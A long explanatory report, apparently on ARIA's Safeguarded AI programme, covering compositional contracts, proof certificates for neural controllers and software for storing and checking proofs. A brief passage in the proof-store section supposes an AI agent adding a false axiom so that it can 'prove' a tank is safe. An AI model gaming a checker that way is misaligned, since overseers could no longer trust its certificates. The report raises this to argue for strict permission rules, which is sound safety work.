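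The proof for the first tank assumed that the village draws at most one unit a minute. Suppose that if the tank's level ever reaches 0, people panic and draw two units a minute to fill buckets. The tank's contract is that its level stays between 1 and 3 as long as the village draws at most one unit a minute. The village's contract is that it draws at most one unit a minute as long as the level has never reached 0.

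Each contract relies on the other. The reasoning is sound, though it looks circular, because what each side does in a given minute depends only on its current state, and what it receives affects only its next state. At the start the level is 2 and the village is calm, so both assumptions hold for the first minute. Both sides are therefore still safe at the start of the second minute, and the same argument applies to every later minute.

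Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, state such a contract as two conditions:

- if the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe;
- if the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

These conditions have the same shape as the machine itself, which has one function from states and inputs to next states and another from states to outputs. A machine with a contract is therefore a machine in a different category, whose objects are sets with some elements marked as safe. The existing theory of wiring then applies to contracts too, and gives a rule for combining them. If the parts meet their contracts, and the wiring makes each part's assumption follow from the guarantees of the others, the whole meets its contract. A second rule carries guarantees along maps, so a proof for the simple tank also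 covers the tank with a temperature.

Contracts can include quantities as well as yes-or-no conditions. Take two neighbouring regions of a grid, and let x and y measure how far each is from its target. Each region's controller pulls it back, but a disturbance in one region spills over into the other:

x′ = −2x + y

y′ = −2y + x

Here x′ is the rate at which x is changing. Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always shrinking. For the first region, try x². Its rate of change is 2x times x′, which is −4x² + 2xy. Since (x − y)² is never negative, 2xy is at most x² + y². Therefore

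rate of change of x² ≤ −3x² + y².

This is the first region's contract. Left alone, x² shrinks at a rate of 3 or more, and the neighbour can add at most y². The same argument for the second region gives

rate of change of y² ≤ −3y² + x².

Adding the two contracts gives

rate of change of (x² + y²) ≤ −2(x² + y²).

The sum shrinks at rate 2, so at most 13.5% of it is left after one unit of time. Finding this bound doesn't require solving the two equations together, and a third engineer could check the addition without knowing how either controller works.

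Now raise the coupling from 1 to 3, so that x′ = −2x + 3y and y′ = −2y + 3x. The contracts become

rate of change of x² ≤ −x² + 3y²

rate of change of y² ≤ −y² + 3x².

Their sum allows x² + y² to grow at rate 2. The system is in fact unstable, even though each controller would work perfectly on its own. If x and y start out equal, each equation reduces to x′ = x, and any disturbance grows nearly threefold in each unit of time.

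A system can be safe even when its contracts fail to combine. If one sign changes, so that y′ = −2y − 3x, the contracts stay the same, because they record only how large the neighbour's influence can be. They still do not combine, but the spillovers now cancel. The rate of change of x² + y² is exactly −4(x² + y²), so the system is very stable. An engineer whose contracts fail to combine has to look for a better contract or treat the two regions as one part.

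Capucci and Myers do this bookkeeping with a quantity they call slack, which is the amount of the parts' shrinking that the wiring uses up. In their convention each part shrinks at rate 1. The first example fits if the unit of time is a third as long, and each contract then reads

rate of change of x² + x² ≤ y²/3.

The wiring uses up a third, so the whole shrinks at a rate of two-thirds per short unit, which is again 2 per original unit. With the stronger coupling, the parts already shrink at rate 1 and the wiring would use up 3, so no shrinkage is left. When one wiring diagram sits inside another, their slacks add up, so a team could keep a running total of the slack for a whole grid.

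### Whether the abstraction pays

Capucci and Myers illustrate their method with a known result from the control theorist Eduardo Sontag, that a chain of stable systems is stable. Control engineers could already prove this without category theory, by adding two inequalities. *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, Fleming and Vasilakopoulou, 2020) had also already used category theory to describe how contracts for physical and computer systems combine when the systems are wired together.

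Capucci and Myers's contribution is to use the same pair of rules for automata, Markov decision processes and differential equations. Their general method does not cover the Lyapunov case, because its quantities lack the structure the method requires. They build that case separately and show that it obeys similar rules. They leave practical software to future work, so a grid engineer could not use the paper yet, but it makes a common toolkit for all these systems more plausible.

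Many mathematicians are reserved about applied category theory, and some are critical, as Laurens reported in the French magazine *Epsiloon*. Wolchover (2026), in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, also found plenty of scepticism, and Capucci told her that applied category theorists are "underdogs". She had expected little from the subject but came to think it showed promise in epidemiology and AI safety.

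The practical objection is the effort of switching. Baez and others told Wolchover that category theorists have no influence in climate science, partly because today's climate models work well enough, even though scientists patch their parts together without much rigour. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who leads one of ARIA's theory projects, said that modellers ask how long rebuilding their models would take: "It's a big investment before you can reap the benefits." The approach has had partial success in epidemiology, where Baez, the Topos Institute and the computer scientist Nate Osgood built StockFlow, a package that lets specialists model different aspects of an outbreak and combine them. Osgood teaches it to his students, but it has not spread among epidemiologists.

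ARIA's bet on AI agents weakens this objection, since an agent could do much of the rebuilding. But engineers would still have to read the new model and satisfy themselves that it describes their grid.

Capucci defended the work in a comment on Baez's post, calling it "next-gen control theory". He said that much of it combines existing ideas, and that the novelty is mostly in combining them all at once. He thinks better control of electricity grids, which human experts now largely balance by hand, is a good reason to do it.

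Baez doubts whether he should help, and has stayed out of the programme. His earlier mathematics, which his team uses to model epidemics, was one inspiration for DOTS. He worries that such flexible methods can be used for purposes their inventors never chose, but he would rather category theorists worked on safeguards than on making AI more powerful. Capucci accepts that nobody working at this level of abstraction can rule out bad uses, and thinks mathematicians should promote good ones and be politically active.

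### The 22 teams

In its 2024 call, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It funded 22 teams. Each had to pick a problem that might plausibly prove critical to the common language, but did not have to solve the whole of it. By August 2026 ARIA listed fifteen of the projects as active and seven as closed, and the closed list was unchanged in late September.

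| Approach | Active | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| General theories of systems and of categorical programming | Myers; Capucci; Corfield; Gambino | Master and Mihejevs |
| String diagrams and distances between behaviours | Sobocinski; Bonchi | Zanasi |
| Foundations of probability | Staton | Kammar |
| Petri nets and event structures | Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos | |
| Types and logics for programs | Rajani and Orchard; Komendantskaya and Atkey | Yoshida; Silva |
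| Learning theory and simplified models | Rosas | Kosoy |
| Certificates and verification methods | Abate; Giacobbe; Calinescu | Gogioso |

**String diagrams** are pictures of boxes and wires with exact rules for when two pictures describe the same process. A rule that lets a box slide through a copying point holds for ordinary functions but fails for random ones. For example, tossing one coin and copying the result always gives two matching results, while tossing two coins gives a match only half the time. Fabio Zanasi, at University College London, set out to find complete sets of rules for several kinds of random process, meaning rules that can turn any diagram into any other that describes the same process. Filippo Bonchi's group in Pisa works on measuring how far apart two behaviours are, which would let people say that one model approximates another within a stated error.

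The work on **probability** deals with cases where some odds are known and others are not. Sam Staton's team at Oxford studies imprecise probability, which gives bounds on the chance of unsafe behaviour instead of a single number. The team also studies ways of tracking changes to models. Ohad Kammar's project at Edinburgh, now closed, used quasi-Borel spaces, which can handle random functions where standard probability theory has trouble. Modellers need random functions when the unknown is a whole demand curve instead of a single number. Kammar planned a small core language based on these spaces, into which other teams could translate their own languages.

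Hadzihasanovic's group in Tallinn extends **Petri nets** to systems that change mode, so that the available places and events can change. Alex Kavvos, at Bristol, uses **event structures**. These record which events must come before others and which cannot both happen. Both approaches suit supply chains and computer networks, where many things happen at once and their order matters more than their exact timing.

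In programming, a **type** is a label that stops people from combining things that don't belong together. Baez gave Wolchover the example of the number 35, which in an epidemic model might mean dollars, people or doses of a drug. Nobuko Yoshida's project at Oxford, now closed, used probabilistic session types, which describe the messages that independent programs may exchange and how likely each one is. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard, at Kent, are developing types for the quantitative analysis of programs that make random choices.

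Vanessa Kosoy's closed project approached AI safety through learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can work out from limited experience. Fernando Rosas, at Sussex, works on models that describe one system at several levels of detail. He draws on computational mechanics, a framework for finding the smallest set of states that predicts a system's future as well as its entire past does. The remaining teams work mainly on verification, and Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe have produced certificates for systems that contain neural networks.

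Staton's project received £682,000, Abate's £234,000 and Yoshida's £85,000, according to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*.

Capucci and Myers both credit ARIA grants in their paper on contracts, and they thank Corfield and Giacobbe, two other grant holders, for discussions. ARIA had hoped for such exchanges. It planned to survey all Creators confidentially twice a year about whose results they were using, and to take the answers into account when judging each project. Corfield told readers of Baez's blog post *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) that the first months had largely been "great fun", spent discussing practical and theoretical ideas with other category theorists. His *Philosophical Applied Category Theory* (2026) lists questions that DOTS raises for philosophers, such as whether one part of a system can represent another.

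### The promised definition

ARIA promised in its 2024 call that this work would lead to a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates, with one Creator as lead author. The other areas of the programme were to use it as their reference. ARIA planned to explore widely until September 2025, then spend a year and an estimated £1.9 million on a single solution.

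The narrowing was sharper than the call suggested. In November 2025 Baez reported on his blog, in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), that Dalrymple had cut all but a few teams off from the main project and left them free to work on whatever they liked. Three strands remained:

- a "categorical core", software for programming with the concepts of category theory, which Baez thought Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch of Topos and two others would build;
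- DOTS;
- example applications, including one by Jade Master on Petri nets whose tokens carry data.

Baez was reporting conversations and apologised for any errors. His account fits ARIA's list if "active" means only that a team still has a grant. "Closed" may mean little more than that a grant ran out, since the first contracts lasted only until September 2025. Master's original project is listed as closed, even though Master was still due to build one of the examples.

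Baez also said that Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole framework by September 2026. This was presumably the promised definition, although with several authors.

The promised document does not seem to have appeared on time. In May 2026 Ammann still listed it among the things the programme aimed to deliver, along with a library of results about how systems combine. In late September ARIA's page still described it as the "intended output". Researchers who want to build on the framework use Libkind and Myers's 2025 paper, as Nachmany did in *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (2026), presented at a Topos seminar in August. That paper defines systems, interfaces and wiring, but the promised document was also meant to define specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. The teams building software started without it, and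 the people writing the first large world models may have to do the same.

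## Proof certificates for systems that contain neural networks

The proof for the first water tank took six small sums because it had to cover only three levels and two possible draws. When a neural network controls a pendulum, a drone or a power grid, there are too many states to list. Researchers instead use a function that gives every state a number. Simple facts about how that number changes in one step then imply a guarantee for all time.

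Four of ARIA's theory teams work on problems of this kind. Alessandro Abate's project at the University of Oxford, which the university calls SAINT, is about certifying AI agents that act in the world. Mirco Giacobbe, at Birmingham, develops certificates for specifications in temporal logic, which formalises words such as "always" and "eventually". Radu Calinescu's ULTIMATE project at York aims to build a single framework for modelling and verifying random systems and for synthesising ones that meet a specification. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey study the logic behind verified machine learning. Much of the method predates the programme, and some of the main results came from Austria and the United States.

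### Why checking every state fails

Engineers who want to check every state of a continuous system must divide the range of each quantity into small intervals and treat each combination of intervals as a single state. A hundred intervals may be enough for one quantity. With a hundred intervals each, two quantities, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, give 10,000 combinations, and ten quantities give 10²⁰. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls this growth state-space explosion.

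Randomness makes the problem worse, because treating an interval as one state introduces a small error at every step, and the errors accumulate. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of states therefore has to grow with the length of time the proof covers.

Engineers could check the tank's old rule by testing around the one known level where its output changed and reasoning about the rest. This method doesn't work for a neural controller, because its output may change at any level, and testing it at a million levels doesn't establish what it does between them.

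### A number that falls on average

Engineers have long used two kinds of function to avoid the problem. A Lyapunov function shrinks as the system runs, and the proof that the two grid regions are stable used this kind of function. A barrier function is low where the system starts, high in every state the system must not reach, and never rises as the system runs, so the system cannot reach those states.

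Random disturbances can make it impossible for a useful function to fall every time, as when a gust briefly pushes a drone away from its target. A **supermartingale** is a random quantity that can rise at times, but whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most its present value. An example is a gambler's money in a casino that takes a cut. A gambler who arrives with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever holding £100, whatever games the casino offers.

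Žikelić and colleagues used this fact to define a **reach-avoid supermartingale**. The user chooses the starting states, a target, the unsafe states and a probability p below 1. A continuous function V on the states then has to meet four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed amount ε above zero, V falls by at least ε on average in the next step from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

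If such a function exists, the system has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without first entering an unsafe state. Each condition concerns one state or one step, but the guarantee has no time limit.

Take a heating system whose temperature is x degrees away from its setting. Each step, the controller halves the error and the weather disturbs it:

next x = x/2 + noise.

The noise has mean 0 and variance 1, whatever has happened before. The system starts with x between −2 and 2. The target is |x| ≤ 1.2, and |x| ≥ 20 is unsafe. A candidate certificate is V = x²/4.

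V is never negative. It is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in the unsafe states, so 1/(1 − p) can be 100, which makes p 99%. For the fourth condition, (x/2 + noise)² averages x²/4 + 1, because the noise averages zero and its square averages 1. Therefore

expected next V = (x²/4 + 1)/4 = x²/16 + 1/4

average fall in V = x²/4 − x²/16 − 1/4 = 3x²/16 − 1/4.

At |x| = 1.2 the fall is 0.27 − 0.25 = 0.02, and it is larger further out. So ε = 0.02 works, and V is a certificate.

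The 99% figure follows from averaging V over a very large number of runs, each stopped when it reaches the target or an unsafe state. This average starts at 1 or less, and each step lowers it by at least 0.02 times the share of runs still going. Since V cannot go below zero, a run lasts at most 50 steps on average, so practically all runs stop. The average is then still at most 1, but V is at least 100 for every run that ended in an unsafe state. If more than 1% of runs had ended there, they alone would have pushed the average above 1.

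The proof uses only the mean and variance of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the true chance of failure is far below one in a trillion. If the noise is instead zero 399 times in 400 and otherwise jumps by 20 up or down with equal odds, its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1, but a system that starts at 2 fails about once in 800 runs. The 99% guarantee holds in both cases, so it understates how safe the system is in the first.

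Ammann cites later work by much the same team that gets a better bound from the same kind of function. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) also uses a limit on how far the system can move in one step. V can then reach its unsafe value only after many steps, and at each step it tends to shrink by a fixed proportion. In the paper's example, this raises the bound from 99% to 99.87%.

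### One network proposes, a verifier objects

A person can guess x²/4 for the heating system. For a pendulum under a neural controller, researchers train a second network to be V, in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. A learner trains V on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever one of the conditions fails.
2. A verifier searches all the states, sampled or not, for one where a condition fails.
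3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again. If the verifier proves that there is none, V is a certificate.

Suppose the heating system has normal noise and the learner proposes V = x⁴/16. V is at most 1 at the start and 10,000 at |x| = 20, which would prove a probability of 99.99%. But the verifier returns the counterexample x = 1.5, where V rises from 0.32 to an average of 0.42 in the next step, so the learner has to change V near that point. If the user had asked only for |x| of at most 1.7, the verifier would have found no counterexample, and the same V would have proved 99.99%. Certificates often involve this trade-off between a tight target and a high probability.

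Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, applied the loop to systems without noise. Giacobbe was one of the team, and Ammann cites the paper, which is four years older than the programme. One of its examples is

x′ = −x + xy

y′ = −y,

where x′ and y′ are rates of change and the system should settle at zero. V was a network with two hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. The verifier was an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. The team gave it the conditions for a counterexample within a circle of radius 100. It found one after the first round of training and another after the second. After the third it proved that none existed, which settled the matter for every point in the circle.

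The learner tended to correct V at a counterexample but leave it wrong at nearby points, so the team added twenty random points near each counterexample. With two hidden neurons, the search took 0.06 seconds for a region of radius 10 and 48 seconds for radius 200, and it ran out of time at radius 500. With 50 neurons, it took 12 seconds for radius 500.

The loop may also never end, and a failed search proves nothing about the system. Abate stresses that most of these rules give only sufficient conditions, so a certificate shows that the system is safe, but a safe system may lack a certificate of the kind the learner is looking for. Abate, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy have since shown that, for some kinds of supermartingale, a certificate must exist whenever the property holds, though training may still fail to find it.

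### Training the controller and its certificate together

In the 2022 work by Žikelić and colleagues, the learner trains the controller as well as V. The verifier lays a grid over the states and checks a stricter condition at each grid point. It relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If V has the constant L_V, moving the state by a distance τ changes V by at most L_V·τ. The same move changes the controller's action by at most L_π·τ, and the next state by at most L_f(τ + L_π·τ), where L_f belongs to the system. Adding the effects on V now and V at the next step, the average fall in V changes by at most τK, where

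K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If V falls by more than τK at every grid point, it also falls at every state within τ of a grid point. Training penalises large Lipschitz constants so that the grid can stay coarse.

The team tested its method on three tasks, with a three-hour limit and networks that each had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. On a noisy inverted pendulum, which the controller has to hold upright, the method proved a 92.1% chance of success. An older method, which first proves that the system reaches its target and only then considers safety, reached 47.9%. On a task with two obstacles, the new method proved 90.4% and the older one found no guarantee.

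Another test started from poorly trained controllers. The search for a certificate failed on all three tasks when the team kept the controller fixed, but succeeded on two, with bounds of 96.7% and 80.9%, when they let the learner adjust the controller too. This supports Dalrymple's plan to have the boxed AI train controllers that are easy to verify, instead of looking for proofs afterwards.

The 2023 paper splits longer tasks into shorter ones. In one example, an agent has to cross a floor of nine rooms without touching the walls, while noise disturbs each step. The direct method found no guarantee for this task, so the team trained a separate controller and certificate for each short trip between rooms and looked for a route made of verified trips. The best route has three trips, with success probabilities of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these bounds gives a success probability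 of at least 33.0% for the whole route. None of the simulated runs that the team plotted touched a wall, but the certificate alone doesn't rule out failure in about two runs out of three.

High probabilities are hard to prove because V has to be steep. To prove 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 at the start to a million at the unsafe states, which makes its Lipschitz constant large and the grid very fine. The logarithm of V only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) used this in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* to reduce the constants, and consistently proved bounds as high as 99.9999%. Such bounds also matter for systems made of many parts, because three legs with a 99.9999% bound each would together be safe at least 99.9997% of the time.

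These reach-avoid proofs all treat time as discrete steps. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) built the first such certificates for noisy systems that evolve in continuous time. The certificates also require the system to stay in its target after reaching it. The verifier divides the state space into boxes, computes bounds on V in each, and splits any box whose bounds are too loose to show whether the certificate's conditions hold.

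| Work | System | State variables | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues | Four systems without noise | 2 or 3 | 0.3 to 33 seconds | Stability within a radius of 100 to 1,000 |
| Žikelić and colleagues, 2022 | Linear system with noise | 2 | Limit of 3 hours | 93.3% |
| Žikelić and colleagues, 2022 | Inverted pendulum with noise | 2 | Limit of 3 hours | 92.1% |
| Žikelić and colleagues, 2023 | Nine rooms | 2 | Limit of 4 hours a leg | 33.0% |
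| Neustroev and colleagues | Inverted pendulum in continuous time | 2 | 14.9 seconds a check, about 3 checks | Certificate found |
| Neustroev and colleagues | Pair of random quantities of a kind common in finance | 2 | 21.1 seconds a check, about 11 checks | Certificate found |

### Certificates for computer chips

The strongest result with ARIA's support concerns chip designs rather than systems that contain neural networks. Chip designers use model checkers, programs that decide whether every possible run of a design meets a specification in temporal logic. Checking even a small circuit can take days, so engineers often check only a limited number of steps. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) instead trained small neural networks to act as proof certificates that a design meets its specification.

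One example is a buffer that fills with seven packets, empties, and starts again. Part of its specification is that the buffer will always become full again. The certificate is a ranking function whose value is a positive whole number that counts down at each clock tick, from 14 just after the buffer was full to 1 when it is full again. If the buffer never became full again, this number would have to keep falling for ever, which is impossible. The learner trains the function on random runs of the chip, and a solver checks it for every state.

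The team tested the method on 194 tasks, made by changing the sizes of ten standard designs, with a five-hour limit for each. The method completed 180 tasks, the better of two commercial tools completed 156, and two leading academic tools completed 117 and 57. The networks had hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. In all but four tasks, either the first trained network passed the check or training never produced one worth checking, so the verifier rarely had to return counterexamples. Checking took longer than training in 97% of cases.

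The method failed on all ten versions of one design, a video controller, because training got stuck. It was also slower on easy tasks, taking minutes where the other tools took less than a second. The team warn that the ten common designs they tested may not represent other work. Still, the comparison is better evidence of practical value than a proof about a pendulum, because it tests the method against mature tools on the kind of problem those tools were built for. The work also fits the programme's later turn towards software and hardware.

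### Size

The largest continuous system in the table has three variables, while a model of a regional power grid may have hundreds. The heating example shows how quickly the number of grid points grows as variables are added. For |x| up to 20, the slope of V is at most 10. The system halves x and has no separate controller to account for, so K is 10 × (½ + 1) = 15. Near the target V falls by only 0.02, so every state must be within about 0.0013 of a grid point, and neighbouring points can be at most about 0.0027 apart. One variable therefore needs about 14,000 points. Two variables that needed equally fine grids would take about 200 million points, and four would take about 4 × 10¹⁶.

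Much of this grid is unnecessary, because V is steep far from the target and the margin is small only near it. Neustroev and colleagues refine only the boxes that fail, but each cut still splits a box into four when there are two variables and 1,024 when there are ten. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses the same problem for barrier functions. Linear bound propagation passes linear upper and lower bounds through a network layer by layer, which usually takes much less computation than an exact solver.

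In December 2025 Abate still saw an "acute need" for methods that scale, and wanted better-maintained software than FOSSIL, the tool his group and others released in 2021 and extended in 2024. One way to scale is to drop the solver. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) instead use the training samples to estimate how reliable a certificate is. The result no longer depends on an exact model, but it is statistical and has a small chance of being wrong. Another way is to verify parts and combine them, as Capucci and Myers do with contracts and the nine-room experiment does with legs. That works well only if the bound for each part is very close to 100%.

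Systems also change after certification. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to recover guarantees from an old certificate after a change, which could avoid much of the search for a new one. Its running example again has two variables, the coordinates of a point in a square.

### Noise, time and rounding

A certificate depends on its model of the noise. In the heating example, the average fall in V near the target is 0.27 minus a quarter of the variance. If the variance is 1.08 instead of 1, the fall is zero and the certificate fails. At a variance of 1.05 the fall is still 0.0075, so the same V works for any noise with mean 0 and a variance up to 1.05. It would be prudent to widen the target a little to gain more margin. Learned certificates usually need more information about the noise than its mean and a limit on its variance. The 2022 method requires the full distribution of the noise, which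 must either have fixed limits or consist of independent parts.

Modelling a continuous process in discrete time steps can also introduce errors. Neustroev and colleagues compare the rule "next x = x/2 + noise" with the continuous process it seems to describe, in which x shrinks at a rate of one half per unit of time. After one unit, half of x is left in the step version and 61% in the continuous version. A certificate for the step version therefore does not apply to the continuous one. It also does not cover what happens between steps, when a real system could enter an unsafe state and come back.

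Computer arithmetic can also invalidate a proof, because most proofs treat states as exact real numbers but controllers round them. Suppose the heating controller rounds each new value of x to the nearest tenth. The error of up to 0.05 can raise the average of V by about 0.03 near the target, which is more than the margin of 0.02. Rounding to the nearest hundredth raises it by at most 0.003, which is within the margin.

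Rounding can also spoil the search. Abate and colleagues compared their method with SOSTOOLS, an older program that finds Lyapunov functions by numerical optimisation. SOSTOOLS was fast, but an exact solver timed out when checking its answers for two of the four systems. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid the problem on chips, where all values are already whole numbers. They convert the trained network to integers before checking it, so the proof covers exactly the function they use.

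The verifier is part of the trusted computing base, and solvers are much larger than a proof kernel. Komendantskaya's ARIA-funded work is relevant to this problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) argues that programming-language researchers should take up the subject. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) proposes that programs which mix neural networks with ordinary code should state their guarantees in the code, and that a compiler that has been proved sound should preserve them. One of the paper's three examples is checking the certificates that network verifiers produce, so that users need not trust the verifier.

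Another example is formal proof about loss functions, the penalties that steer training. Researchers usually turn a condition such as "V is at least 100 at every unsafe state" into a penalty by hand. In the 2022 work by Žikelić and colleagues, the penalty can stay above zero even when V meets every condition, because the learner estimates averages from samples. This mismatch wastes training time, but the verifier still prevents a false certificate.

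## Software for storing, checking and reviewing proofs

A certificate applies only to the exact controller, world model and specification used in the check. When an engineer retrains the controller or corrects the model, someone has to work out which certificates still hold. That takes a minute for one water tank, but a model of a national grid that hundreds of AI agents are editing at once needs software to keep track. ARIA is funding such software in two parts of Technical Area 1. The back end (TA1.2) stores and checks models, specifications and proofs, and people use the interface (TA1.3) to write and review them.

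### The joint call and the teams

In a call of 11 February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million for the back end and the interface, and expected to fund three to six teams. Work was to start in June 2025 and last 27 months for the back end and 30 for the interface. ARIA mainly wanted software companies, with strong mathematicians for the back end and strong designers for the interface, and did not expect any applicant to have every skill. It ruled out products that merely wrap a language model for one industry, and any safety work without quantitative guarantees.

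ARIA planned to review every team after twelve months and close projects with no viable way forward. To pass, a back-end team had to work out with the theory teams exactly what the software must do, and an interface team had to design and test a few interfaces. The schedule was tight because the theory was unfinished. The definition of the common modelling language was due in September 2026, which would have left the back-end teams about a year to implement it.

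One of the teams is Ink & Switch, a research lab that helped start the "local-first" movement, which favours software that keeps people's data on their own machines. Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* lists three goals:

- GAIOS, a shared workspace in which people and language models work together on safety-critical tasks;
- Geolog, a store for data that many users can edit at once and audit afterwards;
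- Clearcut, a set of collaboration tools for the programme's mathematicians.

The lab wrote this list when it sought working capital through Manifund, a funding platform, which arranged an interest-free loan. The lab warned there that the programme would probably not reach all its goals in time.

HASH, a startup that combines companies' scattered data into a single graph, leads the work on the interface, mainly through a project called UHURA. The Topos Institute supplies CatColab, a modelling tool it had begun before the call. According to Baez, ARIA largely funds the institute's British branch. Obsidian Systems, a software company, hosts code and design notes for a prototype of Geolog.

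### Five requirements for the back end

Existing proof software is designed for people who work on a few text files and wait for the checker. Ammann wants a back end that lets many AI agents try thousands of ideas in parallel, on models and proofs perhaps several orders of magnitude larger than today's. Her 2026 thesis lists five requirements for this back end.

The water tank can illustrate all five. This version overflows at level 5 and has a working relay. The pump adds 2 units a minute whenever the level is 1 or less, and the village draws 0 or 1 unit a minute. Levels 1 to 4 form a certificate, since a tank at any of these levels will still be between 1 and 4 a minute later. The tank's contract is that its level stays in that range as long as the village draws at most 1 unit a minute. The village's contract is that it draws at most 1 unit a minute as long as the taps have never run dry.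 Another proof combines the two contracts.

Ammann wants the store to hold the pump, the pumping rule, the contract and the certificate as separate, linked objects, so that an agent can find which certificates rely on a certain pump without reading everything else. A text file stores "the pump adds 2" only as characters, with no link to the proofs that rely on it.

Ink & Switch encountered the problem with text in another project, on version control for video games. The Godot game engine saves its scenes as text files. Ordinary version-control programs can merge two people's edits to such a file, but they ignore how its parts relate, so the merged project may not open.

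The design notes for Geolog, which Obsidian Systems hosts, suggest storing identical objects only once and recognising them by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from an object's content. They also mention Merkle trees, in which the fingerprint of a large object depends on the fingerprints of its parts. Changing a part, such as a pump, therefore changes the fingerprint of every design that contains it. Two computers with copies of a large model can find where the copies differ by comparing fingerprints from the top down and skipping every branch where they match.

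Agents would open a separate branch for each idea, leaving the original work untouched. The store would keep failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that an auditor could see how a result came about.

Merging is harder because two edits can each be safe but unsafe together. Suppose one agent fits a stronger pump, which adds 3 units a minute. From level 1 the tank now goes to 4 or 3, and the other levels behave as before, so the design is safe. Another agent, still working with the old pump, keeps the tank fuller by starting the pump at level 2 or below. From level 2 the tank goes to 4 or 3, which is also safe. The edits concern different objects, so a program that merges text would accept both. But with the stronger pump and the new rule together, a tank at level 2 goes to 5 when nobody draws water, and it overflows. Ammann wants a merge to report which requirement the combination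 breaks, here at level 2 with no draw, not just that some lines differ.

Ordinary databases already reject some entries, such as an order from a customer who does not exist. Ammann wants proof checking to work the same way, so that the store accepts a theorem only if it comes with a proof that passes the checker.

Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* shows how a database rule and a proof can be the same thing. A user writes a theory, which states what kinds of objects there are and which axioms they must obey, and then enters data, which Geolog checks against the axioms automatically. The longest example is a Petri net with places A, B and C. One event moves a token from A to B, and another uses up a token from A and a token from B and puts one in C. In Geolog, the answer to whether two tokens in A can lead to one in C is a record of the solution, not just a "yes". One token moves to B and is then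 used with the other to put one in C, and the record traces every token from start to finish.

A record that obeys the axioms is a proof. Two of the axioms require every event to receive all the tokens it needs and every token it produces to go somewhere. A user who starts with a single token in A and claims to reach C cannot complete a valid record, because the event that makes C lacks a token.

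A proof is only as reliable as its axioms. An agent with permission to add axioms could add one stating that a tank never overflows, and then easily prove that the tank is safe from overflowing. The store therefore needs strict rules about who may change what. ARIA asked for these rules in its call, along with encryption.

An agent that needs a thousand guesses to find a certificate waits almost 17 minutes if each check takes a second, including the trip over a network, but only one second if each check takes a millisecond. Ammann therefore wants the checker close to the AI model, possibly on the same hardware, and wants many processors to share the work. The tank's certificate takes eight sums, two for each level, and eight processors could do them simultaneously because no sum depends on another.

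A fast checker may be harder to trust, because fast parallel programs are hard to get right and a kernel is trustworthy because it is small and simple. One solution would be to search with the fast checker and then check the final proof with a small, slow one.

ARIA also asked for checkers for several kinds of proof, including Lean proofs, the neural certificates described in the previous section, proofs from SMT solvers, and proofs that compare two programs that make random choices. The list also includes certificates of positivity, which show that a formula is never negative. For example, writing x² − 2xy + y² as (x − y)², as in the proof about the two grid regions, is a small certificate of positivity. Each checker enlarges the trusted computing base unless they all pass their proofs to a single kernel.

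Ammann wants every agent to read and write its own copy of the store, so that none has to wait for the network or another agent. The copies exchange their changes later. Obsidian Systems' *Why CRDTs as Queries* explains why this is difficult. In an ordinary database with backup copies, a single authority can decide the order of writes, but here there is none.

The usual solution is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which guarantees that copies with the same changes reach the same state. In the design the note describes, no copy alters a recorded change, and each copy calculates the current state from its changes by a fixed rule. If the rule ignores the order in which the changes arrived, any two copies that have the same changes must agree.

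Even if the two agents' copies converge, they could converge on the strong pump with the new rule, which is the design that overflows. Every theorem in the store would still be true of the versions it refers to, but none would cover the merged tank. A store that lets agents work without waiting therefore has to check the design again after each merge, before anyone uses it.

### One change, step by step

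For example, a water company might keep 1,000 such tanks in a store of this kind, each with its own certificate. Twelve of them use the same model of pump, and the manufacturer releases a stronger one.

1. An agent edits the pump in its own copy, so that it adds 3 units a minute instead of 2.
2. The store follows the links from the pump and finds the twelve certificates that rely on it. The villages' contracts, and the proofs that combine each village with its tank, rely only on the tank's contract, which has not changed.
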